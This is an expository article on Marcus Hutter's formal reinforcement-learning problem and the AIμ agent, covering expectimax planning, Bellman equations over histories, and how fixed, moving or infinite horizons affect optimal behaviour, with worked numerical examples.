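# Hutter's general reinforcement-learning problem: optimal behaviour up to a fixed horizon in an unknown environment

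## What is the problem Hutter posed?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and must learn from these rewards what to do. Most results in the field rest on simplifying assumptions about the agent's environment, for instance that the same situations recur and that the agent can see everything that matters. In April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter dropped these assumptions and asked what the best possible behaviour would then be. He wanted a formal solution, meaning a rigorous definition that singles out one answer, even if no computer can compute it.

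In a shorter report that December, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) explained that two older theories each covered part of the problem. Sequential decision theory can be used to work out how to act when the probabilities are known, as in backgammon. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, can be used to predict when they are unknown, provided that the prediction does not affect what happens, as with a weather forecast. Neither theory covers driving a car, because the driver does not know the probabilities and every turn of the wheel changes what happens next. Hutter put poker and auctions in the same class, and combined the two theories into a single agent, AIXI, to handle such problems.

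Hutter developed the theory at length in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in 2005 and which he usually cites as 2004. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers the same material more accessibly and adds the results from the intervening twenty years.

Hutter intended the problem to be general. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the most readable of the early accounts, he starts from the observation that most, perhaps all, facets of intelligence amount to maximising some measure of success. Outside special cases, the designer knows neither that measure nor the environment in advance. Hutter claims that every problem of artificial intelligence can be stated this way, which is plausible but not proved, and he supports the claim by working through sequence prediction, games such as chess, finding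 the minimum of a function, and learning from examples.

### One cycle of interaction

The agent and its environment interact in numbered cycles. In cycle k, the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. (Hutter wrote y for actions and x for percepts; the later literature uses a and e.) One of his examples is an agent that plays one game of chess after another. Its action is a move and its observation is the opponent's reply. The reward is 0 until the game ends, and is then 1 if the agent has won without making an illegal move.

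The history at the start of cycle k is the full record so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every history, including all those that will never come about, so it is a complete plan for every contingency. An environment μ is a rule of the opposite kind. It gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action:

μ(eₖ | a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁aₖ)

Multiplying these probabilities cycle by cycle gives the probability of a whole run of percepts for a given run of actions:

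μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = μ(e₁ | a₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · μ(eₙ | a₁e₁…eₙ₋₁aₙ)

At this stage, the formula's only restriction on the environment is that a percept may depend on actions up to and including its own cycle, but not on later ones. Hutter calls environments with this property chronological.

The probabilities may arise because the environment is random, or because it is deterministic but the person describing it doesn't know which of many deterministic environments is the real one. The mathematics is the same in both cases. We can assign a probability to each deterministic environment, and μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) is then the sum of the probabilities of those that would respond to the actions a₁…aₙ with exactly the percepts e₁…eₙ. Hutter shows that the best actions are the same under both descriptions.

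The lifetime m is the fixed number of cycles over which rewards count. The agent's task is to maximise the expected total reward r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ.

Without the reward, the agent and the environment would be much the same sort of thing, since each uses a record of the past to produce its next symbol. The reward makes the relation asymmetric. Hutter wants this because, he says, humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The environment may well learn from the agent too, but it doesn't have to.

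### Unknown and dynamic

The agent isn't told what the environment μ is. It isn't told the goal either, because rewards are part of the percepts that μ generates. The chess-playing agent has to work out from its percepts which moves are legal, and even that winning is rewarded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, distinguishes this problem from planning. In a planning problem, the true environment is given and it is mathematically clear what the best policy is, but it is hard to find a good one with limited computation. In reinforcement learning, the agent must discover the environment while it acts. Hutter's version has no separate training period, so the agent uses up part of its lifetime when it experiments and can't recover any reward it forgoes by doing so.

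The only remaining assumption about the environment is that it is computable, meaning that some Turing machine can work out its probabilities. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can do whatever a program in any ordinary programming language can do. Events in a computable environment can still be random, because only their probabilities have to be computable.

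For the deterministic case, Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each also has a private tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read or change. A physical machine lacks this separation because it is part of the world it acts on.

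The environment is also dynamic, meaning that a percept may depend on the entire past, including the agent's own actions. For example, pulling a lever in cycle 10 may determine whether a door opens in cycle 10,000. Unlike a weather forecaster, the agent therefore influences the evidence it learns from, and if it never pulls the lever, it may never learn that the door exists.

### What goes when the Markov property goes

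Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the last action. Percepts are then called states. Backgammon is nearly such a process, because a player who can see the board and the dice does not need to know how the position arose.

Hutter's problem can be forced into this form by taking the whole history as the state. The standard equations of sequential decision theory, the Bellman equations, then apply. But the history grows in every cycle, so no state ever occurs twice. As Hutter wrote in the 2000 report, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" Without repeated states, most of what makes Markov decision processes tractable is lost. Leike points out that algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring, typically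 rely on visiting every state many times.

Treating whole histories as states also undermines the known guarantees. Leike cites a 2009 result by Auer and colleagues for processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. After t steps, their algorithm has collected at most about d·S·√(A·t) less total reward than the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to another. If the states are whole histories, S grows without limit and d is infinite, because no path leads from a longer history back to a shorter one, so the bound no longer limits how much reward the algorithm can lose.

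An obvious remedy is to group similar histories and treat each group as one state. Hutter saw no similarity relation that would work for all environments. He later tried to have the agent find a suitable grouping, but according to Leike, the search for a good criterion for choosing one had not succeeded by 2016.

Hutter's problem also does not assume stationarity, meaning that the same rules hold in every cycle. The environment may change its behaviour after a thousand cycles, or once the agent has pressed a certain button. The problem does not assume full observation either. In most of the Atari video games that researchers use to test learning algorithms, the last few screens show the full state of play. Leike contrasts this with a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper has to remember what is missing at home because the shelves do not show it. An agent in that position needs a memory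 to act well.

The most serious difficulty in Hutter's problem is that the agent may not get a second chance. When an agent loses at an Atari game, it loses only points, and the game starts again. A robot that drives off a cliff may be beyond repair and learns nothing from the fall. Many theorems exclude such cases by assuming ergodicity, which Leike explains as the agent being able to recover from any mistake, but Hutter's problem includes them. Hutter also treats the case where the agent's interaction with its environment divides into independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, but he considers this special case too narrow to cover all of artificial intelligence.

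Hutter imagines an agent with a video camera for input, a monitor for output, and a reward of 0 or 1. An action and a percept together take up about 2¹⁶ bits, so there are about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs, a number with 19,729 digits. The agent's lifetime is about 2³² cycles, or 136 years at one cycle a second. It will therefore encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs and will rarely meet the same one twice.

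If nothing recurs, an agent can hope to learn only from regularities in its environment. Hutter assumes that such regularities exist by assuming that the environment is computable. He expects the camera images to be full of noise and detail, but the rules that generate them to be short. An agent that learns these rules can cope with an image it has never seen before.

### Why everything is finite

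To avoid questions of existence and convergence, Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between zero and some maximum, and a finite lifetime m.

Finitely many percepts and bounded rewards ensure that expected rewards exist. An average over infinitely many outcomes with ever larger rewards may have no finite value. Either condition would be enough, though some of the proofs need both. Finitely many actions ensure that one of them is best. If the agent could name any positive whole number n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, no action would be best, because a larger number would always bring a larger reward. The assumption that rewards are never negative seems to be just a convention, and Hutter needs it only for a version of his agent with limited computing time.

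Hutter made the lifetime m finite because the total reward may not approach any limit as m grows, and "the policy with the highest total" would then have no clear meaning. He says that enabling a computer to find the best policy was not his main reason. He also notes that many of the theorems still hold, suitably generalised, when one relaxes some or all of these conditions.

The assumptions make the number of deterministic policies finite. Such a policy specifies an action for each sequence of percepts that the agent could have received so far. With two actions, two percepts and three cycles, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such sequences, and so 2⁷ = 128 policies. With ten cycles, there are 1,023 sequences, and the number of policies has 308 digits, which is too many to check one by one in practice. Still, if μ is known and computable, a best policy exists and a machine with enough time would find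 it.

### What unlimited computing power would leave undone

Hutter remarks that with unlimited computing power, playing chess perfectly would become trivial. The rules fix every legal continuation, so the machine could follow all of them to the end and choose the best. The notoriously slow search problems that computer scientists call NP-complete would also become trivial. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not. A machine driving a car has nothing to search, because nobody has written down what the road, the weather and the other drivers will do in response to each turn of the wheel. Hutter says it is already a challenge to define such a problem properly, let alone to present an algorithm for it.

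Hutter's complaint is that there was no definition of driving as well as possible against which to measure a self-driving car. Google's cars had covered more than a million kilometres on public roads by 2014, as Leike mentions, but they showed that engineers can build a car that drives acceptably, which does not refute him. A better objection is that one could supply the definition by building a traffic simulator and calling a policy optimal if it does best in the simulator. That works, but only because the agent is then given the environment, which makes driving the same kind of problem as chess, only larger. The real road may differ from the simulator, and the agent has to act there without knowing how the two differ.

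Hutter proposed AIXI to supply the missing definition. He had to say what "best" means for an agent that does not know μ, which first required an exact account of what is best for an agent that knows μ.

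## What is optimal behaviour when the environment is known?

An agent that knows the true environment μ before its first cycle has no rules left to discover, but it still can't foresee everything that will happen, because μ gives only probabilities. Hutter calls such an agent AIμ if it obtains the highest expected total reward. He considers AIμ unremarkable because it restates the core of sequential decision theory, but he needs it because he later obtains AIXI by replacing μ in its formula. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis accompanying a software demonstration of such agents, treats AIμ as a pure planning problem and as a benchmark for agents that have to learn.

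### The value of a policy

If the environment is deterministic, a policy leads to exactly one run of percepts, and its value from cycle k onwards is the sum of the rewards in that run, rₖ + … + rₘ. If the environment is random, the agent has to average over the possible runs. Let h stand for the history at the start of cycle k. The value of a policy π over cycles k to m is then:

Vₖ(π, h) = Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · μ(eₖ…eₘ | h aₖ…aₘ)

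The sum is over all possible percept sequences eₖ…eₘ. For each sequence, the actions aₖ…aₘ are those that π prescribes given the percepts received so far.

Hutter also writes the value as an average over deterministic environments. The agent keeps only the environments that would have produced the percepts in h in response to its past actions, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It then averages the reward that π would collect in each of them. This form makes it clear that even an agent that knows μ gains information in every cycle, because each new percept can rule out some of these environments.

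AIμ follows the policy with the highest value at the start of cycle 1, when the history is empty. Leike calls a policy optimal only if it has the highest value after every history, but a policy with the highest value at the start already takes an optimal action after every history it can reach. A policy with almost the highest value at the start, however, may still act disastrously after some unlikely history, because the low probability of that history keeps the expected loss small.

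### Working backwards from the last cycle

We could find the best policy by calculating the value of every policy, but there are usually far too many of them. It is much quicker to start at the end. No reward counts after cycle m, so the optimal value from cycle m + 1 onwards is zero, whatever the history:

Vₘ₊₁*(h) = 0

Now take any earlier cycle k, and suppose that we have already worked out the optimal values for cycle k + 1. If the agent performs action a after history h, it receives percept e with probability μ(e | h a). The percept contains a reward r, and it leaves the agent with the longer history h a e, from which it can expect a further Vₖ₊₁*(h a e) if it acts optimally. The value of the action is the average over percepts:

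Vₖ*(h a) = Σₑ μ(e | h a) · [r + Vₖ₊₁*(h a e)]

The optimal value of the history is the value of the best action:

Vₖ*(h) = maxₐ Vₖ*(h a)

These two equations give the optimal values for cycle m, then for cycle m − 1, and so on back to cycle 1. In each cycle, AIμ performs an action with the highest value.

No policy can do better, and the proof also works backwards from cycle m. Suppose that no policy's expected total from cycle k + 1 onwards exceeds the optimal value. Then whatever action a policy takes in cycle k, its expected total from cycle k onwards is at most the value of that action, which is at most the value of the best action. The supposition holds after cycle m, where every policy's expected total is zero, so it holds for every earlier cycle too.

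When several actions tie for the highest value, any of them is optimal, and Leike allows the agent to choose among them at random. Including a worse action in the random choice can only lower the expected total, because that total is an average of the actions' values and can't exceed the highest of them. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that an optimal policy exists even for an infinite lifetime, provided the weights on later rewards have a finite sum.

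### An example: train or earn

In an invented example, an agent has two actions, "earn" and "train". "Earn" gives a reward of 1. "Train" gives a reward of 0 and succeeds with probability 0.5, after which "earn" gives 2.5 for the rest of the agent's lifetime. The agent sees whether the training succeeded and can try again if it failed. The agent knows these rules from the start.

With one cycle left, an unskilled agent should earn, because training would give a reward of 0 and leave no time to use the skill. The agent's optimal value is 1.

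With two cycles left, the values of the two actions are:

- earn: 1 + 1 = 2
- train: 0 + 0.5 · 2.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.75

The agent should still earn, and its optimal value is 2. With three cycles left, successful training would leave two cycles at 2.5 each, which makes 5. Failed training would leave the agent unskilled with two cycles to go, which we have just found to be worth 2. The values are therefore:

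- earn: 1 + 2 = 3
- train: 0 + 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 2 = 3.5

The best action is now to train. Carrying on in the same way gives these values for an unskilled agent:

| Cycles left | Value of "earn" | Value of "train" | Optimal value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | earn |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | earn |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | train |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | train |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.75 | 7.75 | train |

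Training costs the agent 1 now and has a 0.5 probability of raising its later pay by 1.5 per cycle. The expected gain is therefore 0.75 for each later cycle in which the agent earns, so it takes at least two such cycles to cover the cost.

An agent with a lifetime of five cycles should therefore train until it succeeds or until only two cycles remain. It collects 10 with probability 1/2, 7.5 with probability 1/4, 5 with probability 1/8 and 2 with probability 1/8, which averages 7.75. Earning in every cycle would give it 5 for certain, so optimal behaviour leaves it with less than half that amount one time in eight.

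That should count as optimal only if the average is the right thing to maximise. Aslanides appeals to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some measure of utility. That measure need not be the total reward. AIμ maximises only the expected sum of rewards, so a designer who prefers a guaranteed 5 to the gamble has to build that preference into the rewards.

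### Expectimax

Substituting the recursion into itself gives a single formula for the optimal value. With two cycles left, write a, e and r for the action, percept and reward in the first of them, and a′, e′ and r′ for those in the second. The recursion gives:

maxₐ Σₑ μ(e | h a) · [r + maxₐ′ Σₑ′ μ(e′ | h a e a′) · r′]

The first reward r and the probability μ(e | h a) don't depend on what happens in the second cycle. Adding the same number to every option, or multiplying every option by the same positive number, doesn't change which option is best, so we can move both inside the inner maximum. We can also move r inside the inner sum, because the probabilities of the possible percepts e′ add up to one. The two probabilities then multiply to give the probability of the whole run:

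maxₐ Σₑ maxₐ′ Σₑ′ (r + r′) · μ(e e′ | h a a′)

Each additional remaining cycle adds one maximum and one sum to the formula. AIμ performs the action a that attains the outermost maximum.

This procedure is called expectimax, and it can be pictured as a tree. From the current history, one branch leads to each possible action, and from each action one branch leads to each possible percept. This pattern repeats until cycle m, and each path ends with the total reward along it. The agent works back towards the root, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over actions. Each cycle multiplies the number of paths by the number of actions times the number of percepts, so the procedure soon becomes too slow to run.

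Chess programs traditionally use minimax search. They search a similar tree but take the minimum where the opponent moves, because they assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Hutter points out that AIμ does the same if its environment is an opponent that plays by minimax. If the opponent makes mistakes with known probabilities, AIμ takes these into account and may set a trap that a minimax player would reject.

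### Why the order matters

Hutter stresses that the maxima and sums must alternate in the same order as the actions and percepts. The agent chooses each action after seeing the earlier percepts and before seeing the later ones, so any other order would describe an agent with too little or too much information.

In the training example with four cycles left, the correct value is 5.5. Suppose first that we put all the maxima before all the sums. The agent must then commit to a fixed list of four actions, whatever it sees along the way. The best list is to train once and then earn three times, which is worth 0.5 · 7.5 + 0.5 · 3 = 5.25. This is 0.25 too low because the agent can't react if its first attempt fails. If it could, it would try again with three cycles left, which is worth 3.5, instead of earning three times for 3.

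Putting all the sums before all the maxima has the opposite effect. It is as if a coin toss for each cycle settled in advance whether training would succeed in that cycle, and the agent saw all the tosses before acting. The agent then never wastes a cycle on training that will fail. It collects 7.5 if the first cycle in which training would work is cycle 1, 6 if it is cycle 2, 4.5 if it is cycle 3, and 4 otherwise. The average is about 6.31. No policy can achieve this, because a policy can depend only on what the agent has already seen.

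### Whole policies and single actions

AIμ's behaviour can be described in two ways. In the first, it compares whole policies and adopts the one with the highest value. In the second, it calculates the best action in each cycle, then waits for the next percept before choosing again. By Hutter's equivalence theorem, both descriptions lead to the same actions.

Hutter gives the proof for an agent at the start of cycle 2 that counts rewards up to cycle 3, and says that the general case works the same way with messier notation. For these two cycles, a policy consists of an action a₂ and a function that assigns an action a₃ to each possible percept e₂. The agent has to find the function with the highest expected reward. Because the action assigned to one percept doesn't restrict the action assigned to another, the agent can find the best a₃ for each e₂ separately. The highest average over e₂ that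 any function achieves therefore equals the average over e₂ of the highest expected reward the agent can get after each percept. With two actions and ten percepts, there are 1,024 such functions, but the agent needs to make only ten choices between two actions.

An agent that chooses its whole policy before cycle 1 therefore behaves like an agent that plans afresh in every cycle, if both break ties in the same way. AIμ learns from its percepts which part of its plan applies, but it never has a reason to change the plan.

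The result depends on the fixed lifetime. Hutter also considers agents whose last counted cycle moves later as they get older, such as agents that always look ten cycles ahead. An agent like this pursues a slightly different goal in each cycle, so the policy it prefers may change from one cycle to the next.

The step from the recursion to the single formula also requires the probabilities to add up to one. They may not if there is some chance that the environment stops sending percepts. Leike constructed an environment in which the recursion and the single formula give different best actions. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues for ever without giving any more. The recursion includes the reward of 1, so the first action has the higher value. The single formula leaves out every future in which the environment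 stops, because it weights each total reward by the probability that the whole run of percepts up to cycle m occurs. This probability is zero after the first action, so the second action has the higher value. The problem doesn't affect AIμ, because μ is by definition an environment that always sends a next percept, but it matters for agents that use other probabilities.

### Bellman's equations with histories as states

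The recursion is a version of the equations that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. In their usual form, they concern an agent that moves between states. Let U(i) be the highest expected total reward from state i onwards, R(i) the reward for being in state i, and M(i, a, j) the probability that action a leads from state i to state j. Then:

U(i) = R(i) + maxₐ Σⱼ M(i, a, j) · U(j)

Hutter matches this to his own recursion term by term. The state i is the history h, and R(i) is the last reward in it. The state j is a history one cycle longer, h a e, and M(i, a, j) is μ(e | h a). M(i, a, j) is zero if j doesn't extend i by the action a and one percept. The two recursions differ only in that U counts the reward the agent has just received, while Vₖ* starts with the next one.

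Researchers still define values on histories. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) does so for environments without a fixed end and characterises the values as solutions to Bellman equations.

With histories as states, though, no state occurs twice, so the agent can't calculate a state's value once and reuse it. In the training example, if a skilled agent that trains again just wastes a cycle, an agent with a lifetime of five cycles may face any of 80 histories when it has to choose an action. Nine values would be enough, because only whether the agent is skilled and how many cycles remain matter, and these can combine in only nine ways. But if everything in the history might matter, the agent has to calculate all 80 values. For this reason, Hutter finds the explicit expectimax formula more natural for his problem than Bellman's form, which he regards as only superficially recursive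 here.

### An agent that looks only one reward ahead

In some problems, such as weather forecasting, an agent loses nothing by maximising only its next reward, because its forecasts don't affect the weather. When actions have later effects, this greedy approach can fail badly. In the training example, a greedy agent always chooses to earn and collects a total reward of 5 over five cycles, when it could have expected 7.75.

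Hutter gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives no reward until it wins a game. If the agent considers only the next reward, every legal move that doesn't immediately give checkmate has an expected reward of zero. Most of the time, it therefore has no basis for preferring one move to another and chooses more or less arbitrarily.

Hutter concludes that the greedy agent would still play very badly if it were rewarded more often, for instance according to the number of pieces on the board. It would take a pawn with its queen even if the opponent could take the queen on the next move, because that loss falls outside its horizon. The rewards would also encourage it to capture pieces even when this doesn't help it win.

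An agent that maximises the sum of all its rewards tries to win as many games as possible, and so to win them quickly. Hutter says that an agent with a limited horizon performs equally well if the horizon is much longer than a typical game. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines a limited-horizon value that counts only the next H rewards.

### Independent episodes

Hutter could prove exactly how long the horizon needs to be for one kind of environment, in which the cycles fall into separate episodes and the percepts in each episode depend only on the actions and percepts in that episode. The probability of a whole run of percepts is then the product of the probabilities for the individual episodes, and the agent can ignore everything outside the current episode when it chooses an action.

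To prove this, Hutter again works backwards. Let C be the highest expected total that the agent can obtain in all later episodes. Nothing the agent does now can change C, so the optimal value at the start of the next episode is C whatever the history. One cycle earlier, C is added to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The same argument applies to each earlier cycle of the episode. The agent therefore chooses the same actions as if its lifetime ended with the current episode. If no episode lasts longer than l cycles, any horizon of at least l cycles reaches the end of the current episode, and a longer horizon doesn't change the agent's actions, even if its lifetime is infinite.

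A series of chess games meets the condition if each game takes a fixed number of cycles and the opponent carries nothing over from earlier games. If each game instead begins as soon as the last one ends, the games aren't independent, because a quick win leaves more time for later games. They also aren't independent if the opponent learns from one game to the next. The agent may then do well to lose an early game to mislead the opponent about how the agent plays.

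Suppose that, in the training example, the agent loses any acquired skill after every fifth cycle. An agent with a lifetime of 100 cycles then behaves in each block of five as if the block were its whole life. If it is still unskilled in cycle 4, it earns rather than trains, because only two cycles of the block remain. If the skill instead lasts for life, the same agent should still train in cycle 4 if it is unskilled, whereas an agent with a lifetime of five cycles should earn.

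## Why fix the horizon, and what happens without a fixed one?

Hutter counts rewards only up to a fixed cycle m. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four ways to treat the horizon in Markov decision processes: the task lasts a fixed number of steps, it ends when the agent reaches a final state, or it goes on for ever, with the agent either counting later rewards less or maximising its average reward. Having to choose a horizon is awkward for Hutter because he wants a theory that leaves the designer nothing to adjust. He calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model.

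### What a fixed lifetime provides

If rewards are bounded and the horizon m is finite, the total reward is finite even if later rewards aren't discounted. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that not discounting avoids a systematic preference for early rewards, and that a finite horizon suits tasks with a known end.

A finite m also ensures that a best policy exists. *Time Consistent Discounting*, by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, calls a fixed lifetime time-consistent, meaning that the agent never revises its plan merely because time has passed.

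If the designer knows that the agent will run for m cycles, maximising the total reward over those cycles is the correct objective. Hutter points out that real lifetimes are always finite, though usually long.

### What it costs

The designer rarely knows m. As Hutter says, how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. The designer could instead assume that the agent survives each cycle with some probability, which makes its lifetime random. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) recalls an old result that a problem with an infinite lifetime and discounted rewards can be read as one with such a random lifetime, which may be arbitrarily long but is finite with probability one. The designer must still choose the survival probability, which is no less arbitrary than choosing m.

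A fixed lifetime also makes the agent indifferent to when its rewards arrive. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, worth k/(k + 1) if it collects in cycle k, and every other reward is 0. The prize approaches 1 the longer the agent waits. An agent with a lifetime of a million cycles could collect 0.99 in cycle 99, but it will wait until the millionth cycle to gain less than 0.01 more. If its owner switches it off even one cycle before then, it gets nothing.

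Finally, Lattimore and Hutter conclude that a fixed lifetime makes it impossible to analyse long-run behaviour. Many theorems about learning concern what happens as the number of cycles grows without limit, for instance whether an agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. With a fixed lifetime, no reward counts after cycle m, so every action is equally good from then on.

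### A window that moves with the agent

An agent that always considers only the next h rewards doesn't need a lifetime fixed in advance. Chess programs often work like this. They search a fixed number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is, which keeps the search tree reasonably small.

If the window is too short, the agent is short-sighted. In the training example, even an agent with a window of two never trains, though it does follow its plan.

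A moving window can also stop an agent from ever carrying out its plan. Lattimore and Hutter show this in *Time Consistent Discounting* with the growing prize and an agent whose window is two cycles long. In each cycle, the agent compares collecting now with waiting and collecting in the next cycle:

| Cycle | Collect now | Wait and collect in the next cycle | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | wait |
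| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | wait |
| 99 | 99/100 | 100/101 | wait |

In cycle 1, the agent waits because it intends to collect 2/3 in cycle 2. When cycle 2 comes, cycle 3 has entered the window, and 3/4 is better than 2/3. In cycle k, waiting one more cycle promises an extra

(k + 1)/(k + 2) − k/(k + 1) = 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

This is always positive, so the agent always waits. It plans to collect in the next cycle, for ever, and receives nothing.

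A longer window doesn't help. An agent with a window of a thousand cycles plans to collect in the last of them, but the window moves forward every cycle, so the agent never collects. The greedy agent from the previous section, which counts only its next reward, does better than all of these because it collects 1/2 in cycle 1.

The agent's priorities change with its age. In cycle 1, it gives no weight to a reward in cycle 3, but in cycle 2 it gives that reward as much weight as a reward in cycle 2. A time-consistent scheme has to avoid such changes in relative weights. An agent that counts a reward 10 per cent less for each cycle of delay keeps these relative weights constant, so here it plans in cycle 1 to collect the reward in cycle 3 and then follows that plan.

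Lattimore and Hutter call this failure an example of the worst behaviour inconsistent planning can cause. They also say serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward a player for putting things off like this. That fits Hutter's result on independent episodes, where a window as long as an episode is enough. But relying on a moving window requires some knowledge of the environment, which Hutter's agent lacks.

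### The immortal agent's holiday

The growing-prize example shows what can go wrong if we let m grow without limit to avoid choosing an arbitrary value. An agent with lifetime m collects the prize in cycle m, so collection comes later as m grows, and the limiting agent never collects. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses nearly the same example to show that indifference to the timing of rewards, which may be acceptable when m is finite, can be catastrophic when m is infinite.

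In the earlier and more elaborate example, from Hutter's first paper on AIXI, an agent can earn days off by working. Each cycle is a day, which the agent either works or takes off. The reward is 1 for a day off that the agent has earned and 0 for any other day. Working s consecutive days earns the agent s² days off.

Long stretches of work are much better than short ones. Ten days of work in one stretch earn 100 days off, but two stretches of five days earn only 25 each, or 50 in all. If the lifetime is m = s + s², the best plan is therefore to work for the first s days and take the other s² off. Solving for s gives the total reward:

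s² = m + 1/2 − √(m + 1/4)

With m = 110, this is 110.5 − 10.5 = 100, from 10 days of work and 100 of holiday. An agent that repeatedly worked for two days and took four off would get 72, slightly less than two thirds of 110, because the two days left after 18 complete six-day rounds would be work days.

For a mortal agent, then, working first is excellent advice, and it becomes better as the lifetime gets longer:

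| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday | Share of life on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 66.7% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

But the holiday also starts later each time, on day 3, then day 11, day 101 and day 1,001. On day 50, for example, the best action is to work if the agent's lifetime is 2,550 days (50 + 50²) or any later number in this series. The same holds for every other day once the lifetime is long enough. An agent that follows the limit of these plans therefore works every day and never gets a reward.

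As m grows, the best achievable share of life spent on holiday approaches 100 per cent, but the best policies approach a policy whose share is zero, the worst possible. Hutter calls such agents lazy, although this one works every day and never takes the holiday it has earned.

Hutter's one consolation is that the failure is not specific to AIXI, since AIμ fails here even though it knows the rules. He expects AIXI to learn the rule after trying both actions for a while, and then probably to work for ever, as AIμ does.

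### A limiting action that always exists

For some environments, the best action in a given cycle keeps changing as the horizon m grows and never settles, so taking the limit does not define a best action for infinite m. Hutter found a different definition that always gives one.

Fix a cycle k and a history. For each m, let Aₖ(m) be the set of actions that are best in cycle k for at least one lifetime of m cycles or more. Raising m removes some lifetimes from consideration and adds none, so the sets can only shrink:

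Aₖ(m) ⊇ Aₖ(m + 1) ⊇ Aₖ(m + 2) ⊇ …

None of these sets is empty, because every lifetime has a best action. Since there are only finitely many actions, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and at least one action is in all of them. The immortal agent may perform any action that is in every set. For example, if "left" is best for every even lifetime and "right" for every odd one, both are in every set, and the agent may do either.

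This gives the agent something to do in every cycle, even when the total reward has no limit. It requires no choice of m, and Hutter describes the resulting model as mathematically elegant. But it doesn't prevent laziness. In the prize example, waiting is the only best action in cycle k for every lifetime longer than k, so the set shrinks to waiting alone and the agent waits forever. In the holiday example, work stays in the set on every day. If the agent chooses among the remaining actions by taking the first in a fixed order, it works every day, because Hutter writes 0 for work and 1 for a day off.

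The definition can't help because it guarantees only that each action is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. Any finite stretch of the agent's behaviour is the beginning of an excellent plan for some long lifetime, but the plan's reward always comes after that stretch ends. The whole infinite sequence is not a good plan for any single lifetime.

### Average reward

The average reward is the total divided by the number of cycles, (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m. For a given m, the policy with the highest total also has the highest average. So if we find the best policy for each m and then let m grow, we get the lazy agent again. Alternatively, we can let m grow first to get each policy's long-run average, and then choose the policy for which it is highest.

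That does help in the holiday example. The agent can work for one day and take one off, work for two and take four off, work for three and take nine off, and so on. After ten rounds it has spent 87.5 per cent of its days on holiday, and after a hundred rounds 98.5 per cent. Its long-run average reward is 1, the highest possible, whereas an agent that always works averages 0.

The drawback of maximising average reward in the limit is that the agent's behaviour over any finite period no longer matters, which Hutter calls "the obvious fact (and problem)". If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the first n of them changes the average over m cycles by at most n/m, which goes to zero as m grows. If an agent wasted its first million cycles and then behaved perfectly, its average after a billion cycles would be at most 0.001 too low, and in the limit it would lose nothing.

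Without a fixed horizon, an agent judged by its long-run average reward can always put off doing the right thing. In the training example, an immortal agent that trains until it succeeds has a long-run average of 2.5, and the average is still 2.5 if the agent first spends a thousand cycles earning 1 per cycle. In every cycle, then, starting to train now is no better than starting later, and an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of "later" will earn 1 per cycle for ever. In the prize example, collecting the prize is no better than never collecting it, because one prize spread over infinitely many cycles averages zero.

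The long-run average may also fail to exist. Hutter gives a sequence of rewards that consists of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s, and so on. At the ends of these runs, the average so far is:

| Cycles so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Each new run is longer than all the earlier runs combined, so the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and never settles. If the agent has to choose once between this sequence and a steady reward of 1/2, the better choice depends on when we stop counting, which an infinite horizon was meant to let us leave unspecified.

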